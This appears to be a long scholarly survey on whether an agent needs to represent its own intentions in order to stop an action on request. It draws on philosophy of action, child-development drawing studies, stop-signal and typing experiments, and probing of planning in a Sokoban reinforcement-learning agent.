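She also observes that people know what they are doing only under some descriptions. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank or making a squeaky noise. If a neighbour shouts "stop that noise", the man has to connect the noise with the sawing before he can comply. He does not need to have known about the noise beforehand, because he learns about it from the request.

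The same point holds for whole actions. People often tap a foot without knowing it and stop when someone asks them to. By Anscombe's test the tapping was not intentional, and the person had no practical knowledge of it, but it was easy to stop. So people can stop an action they didn't know they were doing, and at most they need to represent it once the request has arrived.

Practical knowledge may not accompany every intentional action. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the bottom sheet is legible, but he knows that he is writing, and he can stop making copies by lifting the pen. Automatic behaviour is another apparent difficulty for Anscombe. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review of Frankfurt's approach, argues that her account can accommodate passive, automatic and habitual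 actions. If so, an agent can know about a habitual action in her sense without thinking about it.

### Absorbed skill

Hubert Dreyfus argues that people absorbed in a skill do not represent what they are doing at all. In *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (2006), he compares knowledge to a building whose conceptual upper floors rest on a ground floor of bodily coping. His later *Response to McDowell* (2007) describes this coping. Someone leaving a room shapes a hand to the doorknob without seeing it *as* a doorknob. Jean-Paul Sartre, running after a streetcar, found no "I" in the experience. Dreyfus heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes makes a move before he can take in the position.

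Dreyfus holds that people absorbed in a skilled action can still stop. He says my coping is mine, and I take responsibility for it, because "I can break off doing it". He also proposes a mechanism that interrupts absorption, in which the brain compares the current performance with past ones and sends an alarm signal if something is going wrong. The person then begins to pay attention and adjusts. In support, he cites neurological models of skilled action, including actor-critic reinforcement learning. On his reading, these models involve consciousness only after the brain has detected a problem.

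An alarm of this kind is a poor model for a request to stop. The guest may say "stop" when the wine is flowing as it should, so comparing the pouring with earlier pourings would reveal nothing wrong. The waiter has to learn of the request in some other way, such as by hearing and understanding the word. Dreyfus says that people can break off an absorbed activity, but he explains only how they come to attend to one that is failing.

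Dreyfus does allow for an "I" at a higher level. He writes that someone always plans and initiates a basic action such as eating dinner or going for a walk, and that the "I" is absent only from the activities that contribute to it, such as reaching for the bread. On this account, a diner who is asked to stop eating represents the action he has to stop, but one who is asked to freeze while reaching has to stop a movement that nobody experiences making. This suggests that people should find it easier to stop a whole activity than one of its component movements partway. The grandmaster is the extreme case, because his arm moves before he has grasped the position and he has little time to call the move back.

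John McDowell, against whom Dreyfus was writing, thinks that concepts and self-awareness pervade skilled action. Adapting Kant, he says there must always be an "I do" in action. He thinks the capacity for self-awareness is at work even when a person isn't paying attention to the action, which doesn't require experts to stand back and watch themselves. He also rejects the idea that the mind is detached from what the body is doing. If McDowell is right, the waiter already has a conception of what he is doing when the request arrives, and the request bears directly on that conception.

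Dreyfus has two objections. The first is that people exercise capacities on particular occasions, so being able to become aware of an action does not show that any awareness is operating all along. The second is that paying attention to a performance makes it worse. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he writes that monitoring helps with learning, coaching and solving problems, but reduces an expert to competence at best. He reasons that if experts were always implicitly monitoring themselves, attending to the action should not harm it.

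McDowell can weaken the second objection by distinguishing between having self-knowledge available and attending to it. He and Dreyfus discussed Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make a routine throw. McDowell blamed a misguided kind of reflection that turns the small movements within a throw into separate actions. Dreyfus accepted this explanation of Knoblauch but maintained that ordinary monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, also breaks an expert's flow.

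Both accept that a skilled adult can become aware of an action and stop it, so their disagreement matters less here than it first seems. They disagree about whether a representation of the action is already present or forms only when needed, which might affect how quickly the person stops. Neither position shows that the waiter must represent his intention as a mental state.

### Knowing how to stop

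A person who can stop pouring knows how to stop pouring, so the question also depends on what knowing how is. Gilbert Ryle held that it is an ability, not knowledge of facts. His best-known argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes from his 1949 book, is a regress. Considering a proposition is itself something people can do well or badly. If doing anything intelligently first required considering a proposition intelligently, then considering that proposition would first require considering another, and nobody could ever begin.

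Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001). They hold that knowing how to pour wine means knowing, of some way of pouring, that it is a way for oneself to pour, and grasping this in the practical manner that acting requires. They respond that Ryle's argument needs the premise that people use knowing how whenever they do something, which is plausible only for intentional actions and not, for example, for digesting food. If considering a proposition is not an intentional action, they argue, it need not draw on further knowledge, and the regress never starts. If it is intentional, people can use their knowledge without considering a proposition. They borrow an example from Carl Ginet, in which someone shows that they know turning the knob opens the door by turning it as they leave, without formulating that thought.

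This is almost the same example as Dreyfus's doorknob, but Stanley and Williamson draw the opposite conclusion. Dreyfus takes the absence of a thought about the doorknob as evidence that the person is not using concepts, while Stanley and Williamson think the person is using knowledge of a fact without stopping to think about it. In *Against Intellectualism* (2005), Alva Noë finds their reply to Ryle unsatisfactory. He does not defend Ryle's own regress argument but thinks a similar one succeeds.

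Neither side's account of knowing how settles what the agent has to represent while acting. The waiter knows how to stop pouring even when he is asleep. On Stanley and Williamson's view, this knowledge involves the waiter representing a way to stop and himself as the one who could use it, but it does not include the information that he is pouring now or that he intends to. On Ryle's view, it is a set of dispositions, one of which might be to right the bottle when someone says "stop".

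Ryle's regress argument also applies to one version of the claim that stopping requires a second-order representation. Suppose that, to stop any action, a person first had to perform the mental act of thinking about the intention behind it. People can also stop thinking, so to stop thinking about the first intention, the person would have to think about the intention to think about it, and so on without end, and nobody could ever stop anything. A defender can avoid the regress as Stanley and Williamson do, by saying that the second-order representation is a state the person is in, not an act the person performs first. This makes the claim consistent, but the defender can no longer appeal to what people notice themselves doing when they stop, because such a state need not be noticeable.

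### Meshed control

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) argue in *Cognition in Skilled Action* that cognitive processes contribute to almost all skilled action, even to skills that look purely physical, such as putting a golf ball. They reject Dreyfus's view that skilled action is either absorbed or monitored. In their theory, called Mesh, cognitive control deals mainly with strategy and adjusts the action to its circumstances, while automatic processes carry out much of the detailed movement. The cognitive contribution increases with difficulty. A waiter filling the usual glass at the usual table may pour mostly by habit, but with an unfamiliar decanter he has to think about angle and speed.

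Mesh makes it easier to understand how a request takes effect. The waiter is already tracking which glass he is filling and how full it should be, and the word "stop" can change that target without him thinking about his wrist. Automatic processes then carry out the change, just as they would if he had decided himself that the glass was full. On this account, the waiter has a first-order representation of his action at the level of glasses and guests, but not of each movement, and he doesn't need to think about his own intention.

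The theory also suggests when people should find it hard to stop. If cognitive control recedes during easy stretches, a request to stop may take longer to have an effect then than while the performer is thinking about the task. Dreyfus's account suggests a similar delay for experts at their best, so observing one would not decide between the two accounts. A better test would compare easy and difficult stretches of the same expert's performance, because Mesh, unlike Dreyfus's account, gives cognition a regular part in skilled action that grows as the task becomes harder.

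According to a University of Oslo (2020) abstract on meshed architecture, habits are not merely automatic and can initiate control from the bottom up, and emotion, materials and surroundings also shape a skilled performance. A waiter may slow down because the bottle feels light, before he has judged that it is nearly empty. On this view, a stop could also begin with a habit rather than a decision.

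### Second-order desires

Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) seems to support a link between self-control and thoughts about oneself. It separates first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some desire. A person who wants a particular desire to be the one they act on has a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls an agent with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. In his view, wantons include all animals with desires, all very young children, and perhaps some adults.

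Two of his examples are people equally addicted to a drug. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which wins. Both addicts take the drug every time.

The unwilling addict represents his desire, disapproves of it and struggles against it, but still cannot stop, so a second-order representation is not sufficient for stopping. Frankfurt does not treat it as necessary either. He writes that a conflicting first-order desire, or deliberation, may delay a wanton's desire or prevent it from leading to action. A wanton can even reason well about how to get what it wants. If the waiter were a wanton who wanted to please his guests, hearing "stop" could make him want to put the bottle down more than he wanted to pour, and he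 would put it down without considering either desire.

Frankfurt's theory is about whose will an action expresses and whether that will is free. He separates this from freedom of action, roughly the freedom to do what one wants. A person can have either freedom without the other, so an argument about free will does not directly apply to the ability to stop. Frankfurt also says that even the agreement between a person's actions and second-order volitions can be effortless, since some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or struggle.

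Watson doubts that second-order desires explain even free will. He argues that they are simply more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn. His objection also applies to self-control. If a first-order desire to refrain is too weak to stop the addict, a second-order desire that it should prevail helps only if it has some force of its own, and the fact that it is about another desire does not explain where that force comes from.

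### Monitoring without metarepresentation

Second-order representation may still play a role in noticing that something is wrong. People can often tell that they know an answer before they can recall it, and they can feel a movement going astray before they see the result. These abilities are forms of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. On a common interpretation, they depend on second-order representation (also called metarepresentation), in which the person represents the memory or the movement plan and judges it.

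Joëlle Proust, however, argues in *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003) that a system devoted to one task can monitor its own internal feedback through quantitative cues, without representing that it has a memory or a plan. For example, how quickly fragments of a name come to mind could indicate whether the search is worth continuing. When the cue falls below some level, the search ends. People can describe the same process in mental terms, as in "I don't think I know this", but Proust holds that this description is an addition made by creatures that already have a theory of mind.

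If a process can end itself when an internal quantity crosses a threshold, a system can stop what it is doing without a second-order representation. One objection is that "metacognition" may be too grand a word for feedback, which regulates behaviour throughout the nervous system and has nothing in particular to do with awareness of one's mind. This objection is about the label and does not affect the implication for stopping.

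However, Proust's cues come from inside the process, so her argument has the same gap as Dreyfus's alarm. The cues can explain why a waiter gives up on a cork that will not move, but not why he puts down a bottle that is pouring perfectly when asked to stop. For that he also has to represent the request, though nothing in her account suggests that he would have to represent his intention as well.

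### Testing the second-order claim on children

Psychologists have proposed a testable version of the strong claim. Wimmer suggested in 1989 that children's self-control improves as they come to understand the mind. Josef Perner and colleagues later proposed that to hold back an unwanted action, a child has to understand that mental states have effects, and in particular that an urge can make people act against their better intentions. The same understanding lets children see that someone with a false belief will look in the wrong place. Children who cannot yet solve false-belief problems should therefore have trouble inhibiting their actions.

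Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, report two relevant experiments. In the first, 56 children aged three to six sorted cards by colour and then had to switch to sorting them by size or shape. They also heard stories in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and had to predict where the owner would look for it or explain why the owner looked in the wrong place. Success at sorting correlated at 0.65 with both prediction and explanation. Understanding minds and controlling actions are therefore linked, but the link might have nothing to do with inhibition.

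The second experiment measured inhibition more directly. Another 73 children, aged about three to five and a half, had to press a switch when a yellow square appeared on a screen and do nothing when a red one appeared. After the researchers adjusted for age, vocabulary and memory of the stories, the children's success at holding back had almost no correlation with predicting false beliefs (−0.08) or explaining them (0.09). Card sorting still correlated with explaining false beliefs at 0.42. Perner and colleagues concluded that the result was evidence against the mechanism Perner had helped to propose.

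The youngest children, who were between two years nine months and three years five months old, held back on 71% of the red squares even when most squares were yellow. But they pressed for only 37.5% of the yellow squares across the different versions of the task, so some of what looks like inhibition may be a failure to press. The overall average for holding back was close to 88%, which leaves little room for differences between children to show up in a correlation.

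The test also measures whether a child can represent his or her own intention only indirectly, through the child's understanding of somebody else's false belief. In addition, a child who does not press for a red square withholds a movement before it starts, whereas a waiter has to halt one that is under way, which is closer to what stop-signal experiments measure. The study weakens the claim that inhibition depends on understanding minds, but it cannot rule out that some kinds of stopping depend on it.

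Other results that Perner and colleagues discuss suggest where the difficulty may lie. Understanding false beliefs correlates weakly with tasks that only require a child to resist a temptation, but strongly with tasks that combine inhibition with another demand, such as Simon Says, where children must obey a command only if the words "Simon says" come before it. One explanation is that card sorting and false-belief problems both require a rule inside another rule: *if* this is the size game, then *if* the car is big, it goes here. The red square requires only a single rule. But by the same analysis, false-belief problems should be easier than card sorting, and they were not. If the explanation is at least partly right, the hard part of complying with a request is working out when it applies, which means representing the request and its conditions.

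The psychologist James Russell proposes the reverse order. In his view, children need to monitor their actions and act at will to develop even an early form of self-awareness, and they need that self-awareness to understand mental concepts. A child would then learn to stop before learning to think about intentions. The correlations are consistent with either order.

### What a request requires

None of these arguments establishes that stopping always requires a second-order representation, and the unwilling addict shows that having one may not help. The case for representing the request is much stronger, since an agent with no internal response to "stop" cannot comply with it, although it may stop for another reason. For example, a guest who drops a tray might startle the waiter into halting, but the waiter would halt just as readily if the crash had meant nothing.

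Whether the agent must also represent the ongoing action depends on what the request asks for. The waiter is pouring, talking and standing on one foot. He could obey a bare "stop" by freezing completely, without knowing what he was doing. If the guest says "stop pouring", he has to stop one activity and continue the others, so something in him must distinguish the pouring from the talking. An implicit representation, tied to the control of pouring, could be enough if he had practised responding to those words. To obey an unfamiliar request, such as "stop whatever you're doing that's dripping on my sleeve", he has to work out which of his activities fits the description. For that he needs information about his actions that he can use for something other than performing them, which is a modest explicit self-model, though still a first-order one.

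Thoughts about one's own desires are most useful for a stop that a person arranges in advance. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave their drug. He wants to have the desire but not to act on it, and may prudently arrange beforehand to be unable to act on it if it comes. When he does this, he has no craving to resist and no action to interrupt, so he can take the precaution only by representing a desire he does not yet have.

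## How well do people interrupt actions they perform without thinking?

Psychologists have interrupted children in the middle of drawings and adults in the middle of words to test how much control people have over well-practised actions. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave a reason to expect young children to have little control. In her theory, a child's newly mastered skill is implicit and runs as a fixed sequence, which the child can break into and rearrange only after redescribing the knowledge in an explicit form. If she was right, something close to the representation thesis would hold for every skill when it is new.

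### Representational redescription

Karmiloff-Smith called this process representational redescription. It begins once the learner can perform a task successfully, which is where most accounts of learning end. *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) illustrates it with a task in which children aged four to nine balance blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks contain hidden lead, so they do not balance at the centre. The youngest children balance every block by sliding it back and forth until it feels right. Slightly older children balance only the evenly weighted ones. They have come to believe that things balance in the middle, so they try each block at its centre and set aside the ones that fail as impossible. They have not lost the earlier skill, because they go back to balancing by feel when their eyes are shut. The oldest children try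 the centre first and go by feel if that fails.

The youngest and the oldest children both succeed, but on Karmiloff-Smith's account they use different representations. At first the knowledge exists only inside a procedure, which the child can run but cannot take apart or use for anything else. Redescription makes the knowledge available to the rest of the child's mind, then to consciousness, and finally to speech. As this happens, procedures can begin to share parts, and their steps no longer have to follow a fixed order.

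Spensley points out that few skills get worse before they get better in this way, so the theory needed support from a task without such a dip. Karmiloff-Smith chose drawing. In *Constraints on representational change* (1990), she asked 54 children between 4 and 11 years old to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. Most children can draw an ordinary house quickly by the age of five, but to draw one that does not exist, they have to change their usual procedure.

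Children aged four to six left parts out or changed the size and shape of what they drew. Children aged eight to ten also moved parts, turned them around, and added parts from other kinds of things, such as wings on a house. Karmiloff-Smith inferred that the younger children's knowledge was a list in a fixed order, while the older children's was a structured set of features they could use in any order.

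A small follow-up seemed to support her. According to Spensley, Karmiloff-Smith asked eight five-year-olds to draw a house with wings and a man with two heads. All eight could draw the house, but seven failed to draw the man. A child can add wings after finishing the house, but to add a second head, the child seems to have to stop after the first, draw another, and then continue with the body.

Karmiloff-Smith compared the young child's drawing routine to a compiled procedure in computing. A compiled program runs fast, but the separate steps the programmer wrote are no longer there to inspect or change. A child with such a routine could start it and let it finish, but could not insert anything in the middle.

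With the philosopher Andy Clark, she applied the theory to neural networks in "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993). They argued that an ordinary trained network stays at the first, implicit level. A researcher who analyses the network may find that it has learned useful regularities in its task, but the network can use them only for that task. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith concluded that a network would need a further mechanism to redescribe what it had learned. The distinction between implicit and explicit representation does not depend on a network's size, though the networks of 1993 were tiny by present standards.

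### What happened when researchers interrupted the children

Spensley tested the theory by interrupting children while they drew. She asked 28 children, aged from four years eight months to nine years four months, to draw two men. While each child was in the middle of one drawing, she knocked a jar of pens onto the floor, pretending it was an accident, and asked the child to help pick them up. The child usually had to leave the chair and crawl about. If a drawing routine could run only as a whole, the younger children should have had to start the man over from the beginning.

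Every child she interrupted went straight back to the drawing and continued from where they had stopped. Two children were already switching between the two men, so she did not interrupt them. One of these, a five-year-old girl, drew both men's heads and faces before going back to finish the first man.

The children could also make changes partway through a drawing. When Spensley asked for a man with a beard, all but two drew the beard along with the face, although a fixed routine would have forced them to add it at the end. The two exceptions, aged five and nine, were not the youngest. When she asked for a man who does not exist, 12 of the 16 children aged four to six changed something, and 11 of those did so before finishing the drawing. Only three of the 28 children drew the parts common to all their men in the same order every time. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive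 Flexibility*, conclude from these tasks that young children's drawings do not come from an inflexible procedure.

The older children still made more adventurous changes, as Karmiloff-Smith had found. Spensley suspected that the younger ones had not understood what she wanted or had not thought of such changes. She therefore gave another 15 children aged four to six explicit instructions, such as to draw a man with too many of something. Only one child failed on any of the drawings. When this girl tried to draw a man with two heads, she drew two men. She worked on both at once, drawing a head and a body, then another head and body, and only then the faces and arms, which suggests that she was not simply running a routine to its end.

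The spilled pens are good evidence about stopping, but weaker evidence about how the children resumed the task. The half-drawn man stayed on the table, so even a child who had forgotten everything could have seen that the legs were missing. A child reciting a poem would have no such help. In the terms Martin and colleagues use for navigation, the drawing is an artifact that stores part of the agent's history.

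*Rigidity in children's drawings and its relation with representational change* (Barlow, Jolley and colleagues, 2003) tested whether children who draw things in a fixed order can still change their drawings. In the first study, 60 children drew the same things three times, and each received a score for how rigidly they kept to an order. This score did not predict how well they could then alter their usual drawing. In two further studies, with 105 children between three and six, the researchers asked for changes to exactly those parts of a drawing that a child always produced in the same order, and the children could make them. In a fourth study, the children drew without leaving a visible trace, so they could not use the marks to find their place. Rigidity was still unrelated to the ability to change a drawing. This makes it less likely that visible marks had masked an underlying rigidity,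 though the study tested alterations and not recovery from an interruption.

### What survives of the theory

Children had the most trouble drawing a man with two heads. Zhi and colleagues (1997), whose paper is also called *Constraints on Representational Change*, ran four experiments on this task with children aged three to nine. They found more flexibility than Karmiloff-Smith had claimed, and some of the children who appeared inflexible had probably misunderstood the task. However, a substantial number of young children remained inflexible, and their inflexibility was fairly stable over time and hard to explain by misunderstanding or reluctance to try something new. Children who failed tended to draw two complete men, while those who succeeded drew the second head early. Another explanation Zhi and colleagues mention is that the children wanted a symmetrical picture. They found only "qualified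 support" for internal constraints on the order of skilled actions.

Karmiloff-Smith wrote in 1992 that the constraint on sequence in drawing was considerably weaker than she had predicted, according to Picard and Vinter's 2005 review of this research, *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*. Picard and Vinter reject the idea of a compiled drawing procedure. They think that children keep to a familiar order mostly out of habit, since they can depart from it when asked.

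The theory has held up best on when children break off. Five-year-olds are much less likely than nine-year-olds to interrupt a familiar drawing near its beginning. Picard and Vinter studied this further in *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior* (2007). They asked 240 children aged five to nine to draw hybrids, such as a house with wings or a house that had turned into a boot. Some children worked from imagination and others from clay models, photographs or line drawings. The researchers measured how much of the usual drawing order each child kept, and how much of the usual routine the child completed before departing from it. Children who combined the two kinds of object more fully also tended to be less rigid, because they could break off earlier and not because they had become more flexible about the order of the parts.

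In the work that Picard and Vinter reviewed, the most elaborate changes almost always came with an early interruption, but many early interruptions led to nothing elaborate. Children therefore seem to become able to suspend a routine before they can do much with that ability. Picard and Vinter explain the later gains by the size of the units that a child can handle. Five-year-olds change single elements, such as a window. At around seven, children can change the shape of the whole house, and at around nine they can mentally take the house apart and combine its parts with those of something else. Growth in working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind at once, may make these gains possible.

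These experiments refute the claim that young children cannot interrupt a mastered routine. They do not settle whether people can interrupt a routine while their knowledge of it is still implicit, because the critics doubt that the children's knowledge was implicit. Picard and Vinter argue that children who modify a drawing must have conscious access to what they are modifying. Spensley's youngest participants commented on their work while drawing, and one of them, aged five, planned to draw a bigger head to leave room for the beard. A defender of the representation thesis can accept every result and say that these children could stop because they already represented what they were doing.

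### The stop-signal task

A child drawing a man has several seconds to respond to an interruption. Faster actions leave much less time, and psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how much time a person needs to stop. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard version. A person sees an arrow and presses the matching key as quickly as possible. On a quarter of the trials, a stop signal replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person has to hold back the key press. The computer lengthens the next delay after each success, often by 50 milliseconds, and shortens it after each failure. By design, people therefore fail on about half of the stop-signal trials, however good they are at stopping.

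Nobody can time a successful stop directly, because there is no key press to time. Logan and William Cowan solved this in 1984 by treating the trial as a race between two processes. The arrow starts a process that leads to the key press, and the stop signal starts another that cancels the key press if it finishes first. The usual version of the model assumes that the two processes run independently, so a stopping process that finishes too late does not slow the response.

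The model gives a way to calculate the hidden stopping time:

stopping time = RTₙ − average stop-signal delay, where n = number of go trials × proportion of stop trials with a response

A go trial is one without a stop signal, and RTₙ is the nth fastest response time on those trials. Suppose someone completes 200 go trials and mistakenly responds on 45% of the stop trials. Then n is 200 × 0.45 = 90. If the 90th fastest response took 420 milliseconds, about 45% of go responses occur within 420 milliseconds of the arrow appearing. Because the person also responded on 45% of stop trials, the stopping process must finish at about that same time. If the stop signal came on average 200 milliseconds after the arrow, stopping took about 420 − 200 = 220 milliseconds.

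The race model also predicts that key presses on failed stop trials will be faster on average than those on go trials, because fast responses are more likely to finish before they can be stopped. Verbruggen and colleagues advise researchers not to calculate a stopping time for any participant whose results show the opposite.

Reliable stopping depends on how often the stopping process starts as well as how fast it is. In some experiments, people occasionally press the key even when the stop signal appears at the same moment as the arrow and they have plenty of time to stop. Verbruggen and colleagues interpret these cases as trigger failures, in which the signal never starts the stopping process. The calculation above cannot detect trigger failures and overestimates the stopping time when they occur.

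If stop signals are frequent or predictable, people also begin to delay their key presses in case one is coming. Experimenters therefore keep the signals rare, vary their timing, and tell people not to wait. This adaptation resembles the behaviour of the learners that Orseau and Armstrong studied, for which interruptions changed the task, but delaying a key press makes it easier to stop.

The race model doesn't include a representation of the action or of an intention. A signal has to start the stopping process, which has to finish in time. Logan and Cowan allow either an outside signal or an error in the person's own performance to start it, so Dreyfus's alarm and a guest's request could lead to the same kind of stop. But the model describes only timing, so its calculations would be the same even if a person needed an elaborate representation of the action to run the stopping process.

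### The point of no return

The race implies that every action has a moment after which a stop signal comes too late. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes an experiment in which a computer monitored people's brain activity for signs that they were about to move of their own accord, then showed them a stop signal. They could still cancel the movement after the brain activity that precedes it had started, but only if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun.

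People can sometimes stop a response even later, after the body has begun to act. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* notes that on some successful stop trials, muscle activity increases without producing a visible movement. The study also measured the force of people's hands on a sensor and found that a movement followed only when the force dropped below a certain level, so people can still stop an action that has physically begun if it has not reached this threshold.

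A key press lasts a fraction of a second, whereas pouring a glass of wine or typing a sentence is a long series of movements. *Inhibiting prepared and ongoing responses* points out that researchers had assumed, without testing it, that the standard task also measured how people stop an action already in progress. How well people can stop depends partly on how far ahead they have committed. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* defines a motor program as a set of muscle commands that a person prepares before a sequence begins and can carry out without feedback. A robot's action chunk is much the same. If people typed each word as a single program that they could not interrupt, a request to stop would take effect only at the next space.

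### Stopping in the middle of a word

In 1982, Logan tested whether typists have to finish a word once they start it by telling experienced typists to stop as soon as they heard a tone or saw a change on the screen. They usually held back the word's last letter, and word length greatly affected how often they did. If they had to finish the word, they would almost never have held back the last letter, whatever the word's length. They would also have typed more letters after the signal when the word was long and fewer when the signal came late in the word, but they did neither. Logan concluded that typists commit to units smaller than a word.

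There was one exception: people typing whole sentences tended to finish the word "the" and the space after it before stopping. Few key sequences get more practice, so this may be a rare case of the compiled procedure that Karmiloff-Smith expected to find in children. Even so, it delays the stop by only a few keystrokes.

Typists might be unusual because they constantly stop themselves to correct mistakes, so Cohen (2008), working with Russell Poldrack, studied people while a skill was becoming automatic. Participants practised pressing keys in response to a series of positions on a screen. Earlier research had found that this skill becomes automatic within three hours, meaning that a second task done at the same time slows people down much less. From Logan's results with typists, Cohen expected practice to reduce this interference but leave stopping time unchanged. Cohen found that automaticity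 does not impair stopping, which is consistent with Logan's results even though typists have years of practice rather than three hours.

### What a typist does not know

Typists can stop almost at once, but they have little access to what their fingers are doing. Logan and Matthew Crump explain typing with two nested control processes. An outer loop handles language and chooses the next word, and an inner loop turns that word into keystrokes and assigns them to fingers. This resembles the Mesh theory's division between strategic control and detailed movement, but Logan and Crump claim more specifically that the outer loop has no ready information about which hand types which letter.

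In a 2009 study, "The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing", skilled typists saw words, each with a cue to type either all the letters or only those they would normally type with one hand. The one-hand cue made them markedly slower and less accurate, even though anybody who types with ten fingers uses the information about which hand types which letter several times a second. This happened even when all of a word's letters belonged to the cued hand, so holding back keystrokes was not the main problem. When colours marked the same letters, the typists could select them without this disruption.

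Logan and Crump think that the outer loop can pick out letters by colour because it already deals with letters. To pick out letters by which hand types them, the typist has to watch what the inner loop produces and slow it down enough to catch the wrong keystrokes in time. It is a little strong to say that the typist "does not know" which hand types a letter, since typists can work out which hand types a *k* by moving their fingers or imagining it. The information is in the skill, but typists have to perform the skill, or imagine performing it, before they can use the information for another purpose. Their knowledge of which hand types each letter is therefore a good human example of an implicit representation.

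A later experiment by the same researchers, published in 2010, separated the two loops in another way. The computer sometimes corrected a typist's mistake on the screen and sometimes inserted a mistake. When asked, typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. However, they slowed down after their real mistakes, including those the computer had corrected, and not after the inserted ones. People's reports about an action can therefore differ from what regulates it from moment to moment, and the typists' reports would be a poor guide to whether the loop controlling their fingers had detected a problem.

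### Stopping and altering

A typist who hears the tone is like the waiter who freezes when told only "stop". The typist can halt the inner loop without knowing which finger is moving or which letter comes next. Continuing to type with only the left hand is more like obeying "stop pouring", but it is harder because the typist has to separate left-hand movements from right-hand ones, a distinction the outer loop does not normally use.

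So how hard a request is to follow seems to depend on whether it divides the action in a way that the person already represents, rather than on whether it asks them to stop or to alter the action. "Stop using your right hand" is a request to stop, but it is much harder for a typist than "leave out the red letters", which is a request to alter the action. The children's drawings are consistent with this. A beard belongs with the face, which the children already draw as a part of the man, and nearly all of them put it in the right place without trouble. A second head also changes the shoulders and the balance of the picture, and some of the children ended up with two men.

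Even a complete stop needs something outside the routine that can respond to the signal and cut the routine off. In Logan and Crump's account, typists have an outer loop that does this, which represents the word and the instructions but not the details of the keystrokes. Typing studies therefore show that people can stop a routine without knowing in detail how they carry it out, but not that an inner loop working alone would stop in response to a signal. A policy that consists of a single network may have no separate process to do what the outer loop does.

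## Do policies trained without a self-model represent their own plans?

A single-network policy has no built-in counterpart to a typist's outer loop, but training might still produce a representation of what the agent is about to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such a representation in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and they changed the agent's behaviour by editing that representation. The agent's designers had given it no model of its environment or of itself.

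### The game and the agent

Sokoban takes place on a grid, here 8 squares by 8, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes boxes by walking into them and has to get every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no simulator of the game in which to try out moves. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost 0.01 per step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of the levels in an unseen test set.

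Its network has three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network makes three updates, called ticks, to these memories before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this design solve more levels if forced to stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggested planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect, so Bush and colleagues examined the memory itself.

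### Reading the plan

They guessed that an agent that plans would keep track of two things about each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so a probe that reads it from the agent's memory is predicting the agent's future moves.

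For each value k, the probe has a vector wₖ of 32 weights. It computes the score lₖ = wₖ · g, where g is the vector of 32 numbers at that square, and predicts the value with the highest score. The whole probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself.

The researchers measured the probes by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a probe raises false alarms or misses true cases. In the second layer, the probes for box directions scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. Probes for the agent's own steps scored about 0.82. For comparison, they also trained probes on the board instead of the memory. These scored only about 0.4 for box directions, even when given a patch of nine squares.

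Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes that tried to predict the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better with the agent's memory than with the board, although they had 64 times as many weights. The plan therefore seems to consist of directions tied to places on the board rather than moves tied to time steps. If an interruption delayed the agent, those directions would stay correct as long as nothing on the board moved, whereas a timed list of moves would be out of date.

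### How the plan forms

Reading the memory after every tick shows the plan growing. Some routes extend forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets until they meet, and several can grow at once. In one level, the plan was at first to move a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced that one.

The plan can also change when the board does. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some cases but not others. Frankfurt would recognize the first result as purposive behaviour, since the network compensates for obstacles. Blocking this agent's path would usually make it take another route instead of stopping it.

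Holding the agent still does not remove the plan either. When the researchers made it wait five steps before its first move, the plan matched its later behaviour more closely with each tick. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed to wait three steps to do so.

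A forced wait is a simple override, and in these experiments it gave the network more time to plan its actions after release. The one exception involved boards from which the researchers had removed the agent. The network still planned routes for the boxes, but in some levels the plan faded after many steps, and the researchers could not explain why.

### From reading a plan to editing it

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. A robot policy's memory might contain information about the room's lighting because lighting affects every camera image, and a probe could read it even if no movement depended on it. The same caution applies to the probes that Conrad and colleagues trained on their drone policy's memory. To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the behaviour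 changes to match.

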